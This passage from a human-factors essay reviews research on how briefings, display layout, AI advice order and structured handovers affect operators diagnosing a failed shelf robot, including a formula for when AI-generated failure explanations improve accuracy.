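Operators without a briefing also start from a guess and can anchor on it. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* found that clinicians often fixed on a hypothesis from an early feature of the case, and that this was associated with taking longer to reach the right diagnosis. In *Context and clinical reasoning*, some students who had settled on strep throat discounted a new skin lesion that should have made them suspect HIV. An operator who sees the shelf robot's hands halfway out might think of a slipped grip even without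 a briefing.

The fair comparison is therefore with unaided error. Let $U$ be the share of operators who find the cause without a briefing, $R$ the share who find it with a correct briefing, and $W$ the share who find it with a wrong one. If a fraction $q$ of briefings are correct, they improve accuracy overall when:

$$q > \frac{U - W}{R - W}$$

For Meyer's students, the threshold is $(92 - 27)/(94 - 27)$, or 97%. The students hardly needed help, so a passed-on diagnosis had to be right almost every time to be worth hearing. In Manzey's first experiment, the threshold is about 80%, assuming that everyone who rejected the false diagnosis found the true fault.

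If a robot failure were so obscure that only half of operators could explain it unaided, and the students' other two figures stayed the same, the threshold would drop to 34%. In simulation, 84% to 88% of REFLECT's explanations were good, which is below the students' threshold but well above 34%.

The calculation doesn't account for time, and wrong briefings may do more damage when a failure is obscure because operators have less evidence to contradict them. Still, the calculation supports leaving the cause out of the briefing when operators can see it for themselves.

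### Displays that hold the eyes

Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, reviews evidence that head-up displays, compelling 3D displays and managing a fault can all cause tunnelling. So an operator trying to diagnose a robot is at risk even without a briefing.

The evidence on overlays comes from people looking at the real world through a display. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, drivers with augmented-reality head-up displays were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. Pilots with head-mounted displays followed their flight path better but were more likely to miss critical, unexpected events.

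*Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality* describes a surgical training experiment in which participants missed critical events more often when guidance was overlaid on the image of the body. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* notes that overlays distract people even when they are perfectly aligned, and suggests putting the guidance beside the view.

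A disagreement with the machine can also absorb attention. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay) cites flight simulator experiments in which people trying to resolve a conflict with a mission management system neglected visual and auditory alarms. An operator trying to work out why the briefing doesn't match the video could be similarly absorbed.

None of these studies tested a text briefing on a remote operator's monitor. An operator who takes eight seconds to read a briefing could still miss movement during that time. The shelf robot's display should probably put the text beside the live picture and, if a camera detects the upper box moving, replace the text with "Upper box moving". Adding another alarm may not help, because people whose attention has narrowed can neglect alarms.

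### Looking at the scene before reading

Showing the picture first should give the operator a chance to notice the upper box before anyone mentions the grip. But people can also anchor on their own first impression. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes two earlier experiments on decisions under time pressure. People with less time were less likely to adjust far enough away from wrong AI predictions shown at the start. People who received AI advice after making a first decision tended to stick to that decision. The paper suggests from these results that early advice may balance accuracy and speed better.

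*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion in a randomised trial with clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both improved diagnosis relative to conventional resources. It is therefore reasonable for operators to look at the situation before reading the briefing, but the evidence doesn't show that this order is better.

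A six-second look would also reduce the time that a correct briefing saves, from 26 seconds to 20 in the earlier rough estimate. A possible compromise is to show "Don't open the hands" at once with the picture and hold back the suspected cause for a few seconds. The operator needs the warning immediately, and it doesn't suggest a cause.

### Observations, causes and alternatives

A briefing can separate what the sensors recorded from what the software inferred, as in "Recorded: force limit reached while pulling. Inferred: grip slipped." The labels add about a second of reading. Meyer's no-diagnosis group received roughly the first half of such a briefing, the symptoms and urgency without a cause, and did almost as well as the group given the right diagnosis. No experiment here tested the labels, so an operator might still believe a cause marked "inferred".

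A briefing can also leave out the recommended action. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The pilots made worse decisions when an aid gave them wrong information than when they had no aid, and their decisions were worse still when the aid also recommended a response. In Manzey's own experiment, however, people followed the false diagnosis about equally often whether the aid gave only the diagnosis or also listed or carried out the next steps.

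The best recent evidence suggests that offering several possible causes does not cure anchoring. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with or without output from GPT-4. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy the most, by 12 percentage points over no help, while the list made no significant difference.

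The comparison of wrong answers is uncertain because each format had only four to seven wrong cases, and the cases were not all the same across formats. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the model's influence.

The list averaged 209 words and the single answer 63, which take about 52 and 16 seconds at four words a second. Giving two short causes in no particular order would add only a few seconds and might work better than a ranked list, but Spitzer and colleagues didn't test that. At the shelf, "The grip slipped or the box snagged" would still omit the right cause.

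### Linking claims to images and stating what was not checked

Linking each claim to an image and time makes checking easier, and effort affects whether people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. In Manzey's first experiment, people with the aid opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed 91% of the checks for faults that also required them to operate the controls.

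Links help the operator reach the evidence, but 11 of Manzey's 18 misled participants had already opened all of it. *AI Consilium* also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Attaching a question that the operator can answer only by looking, such as "Which box are the fingers on?", might help, though its benefit is untested. Answering it should take no longer than the eight seconds already allowed for checking.

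A briefing can also state what the software didn't check, but the language model can't be trusted to do this. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports that the cause of a failed grasp is largely invisible from outside the robot. Whatever the prompt, none of the models tested behaved differently when their input was not enough to recover the cause. So ordinary software would have to add a line such as "Not checked: order of boxes", which takes about a second to read.

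This would address a gap in research on robot failures, where Frijns et al. (2024) found little work on helping users spot errors that the robot itself has missed.

Naming a specific gap in a briefing is probably more useful than giving a general warning. Despite a general warning, 43% of Manzey's participants followed the false diagnosis. Having seen the aid fail helped more. In the second experiment, two of the 44 people with that experience followed the aid's false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it. Trainers could include false briefings in practice sessions, which would add no time to a real takeover.

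Seeing a system give wrong advice may not make people more critical of it in every setting. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, doctors in training who had seen wrong suggestions were no more critical of later ones. Manzey's participants had a warning light that stayed red after a wrong repair, and this clear feedback may explain the difference.

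### Structured handovers

Hospitals use fixed handover formats so that staff don't leave out important information. I-PASS, a widely used one, has five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong, and a restatement by the person taking over. In a robot handover, the software could fill in the first four.

People don't always follow a handover format. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* examined simulated handovers by 30 participants. In one case, 84% of them didn't mention possible complications. Only one person restated the handover they had received, although the study wasn't designed to test that step.

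Software can make sure that no part of the summary is empty, but a wrong explanation such as "Grip slipped" fits the summary as well as the correct one. Operators could catch the error during the restatement if they described the picture instead of repeating the text. Saying "The fingers are on the lower box, and another box is on top" takes about five seconds, and an operator who can't finish the sentence knows what to look at next.
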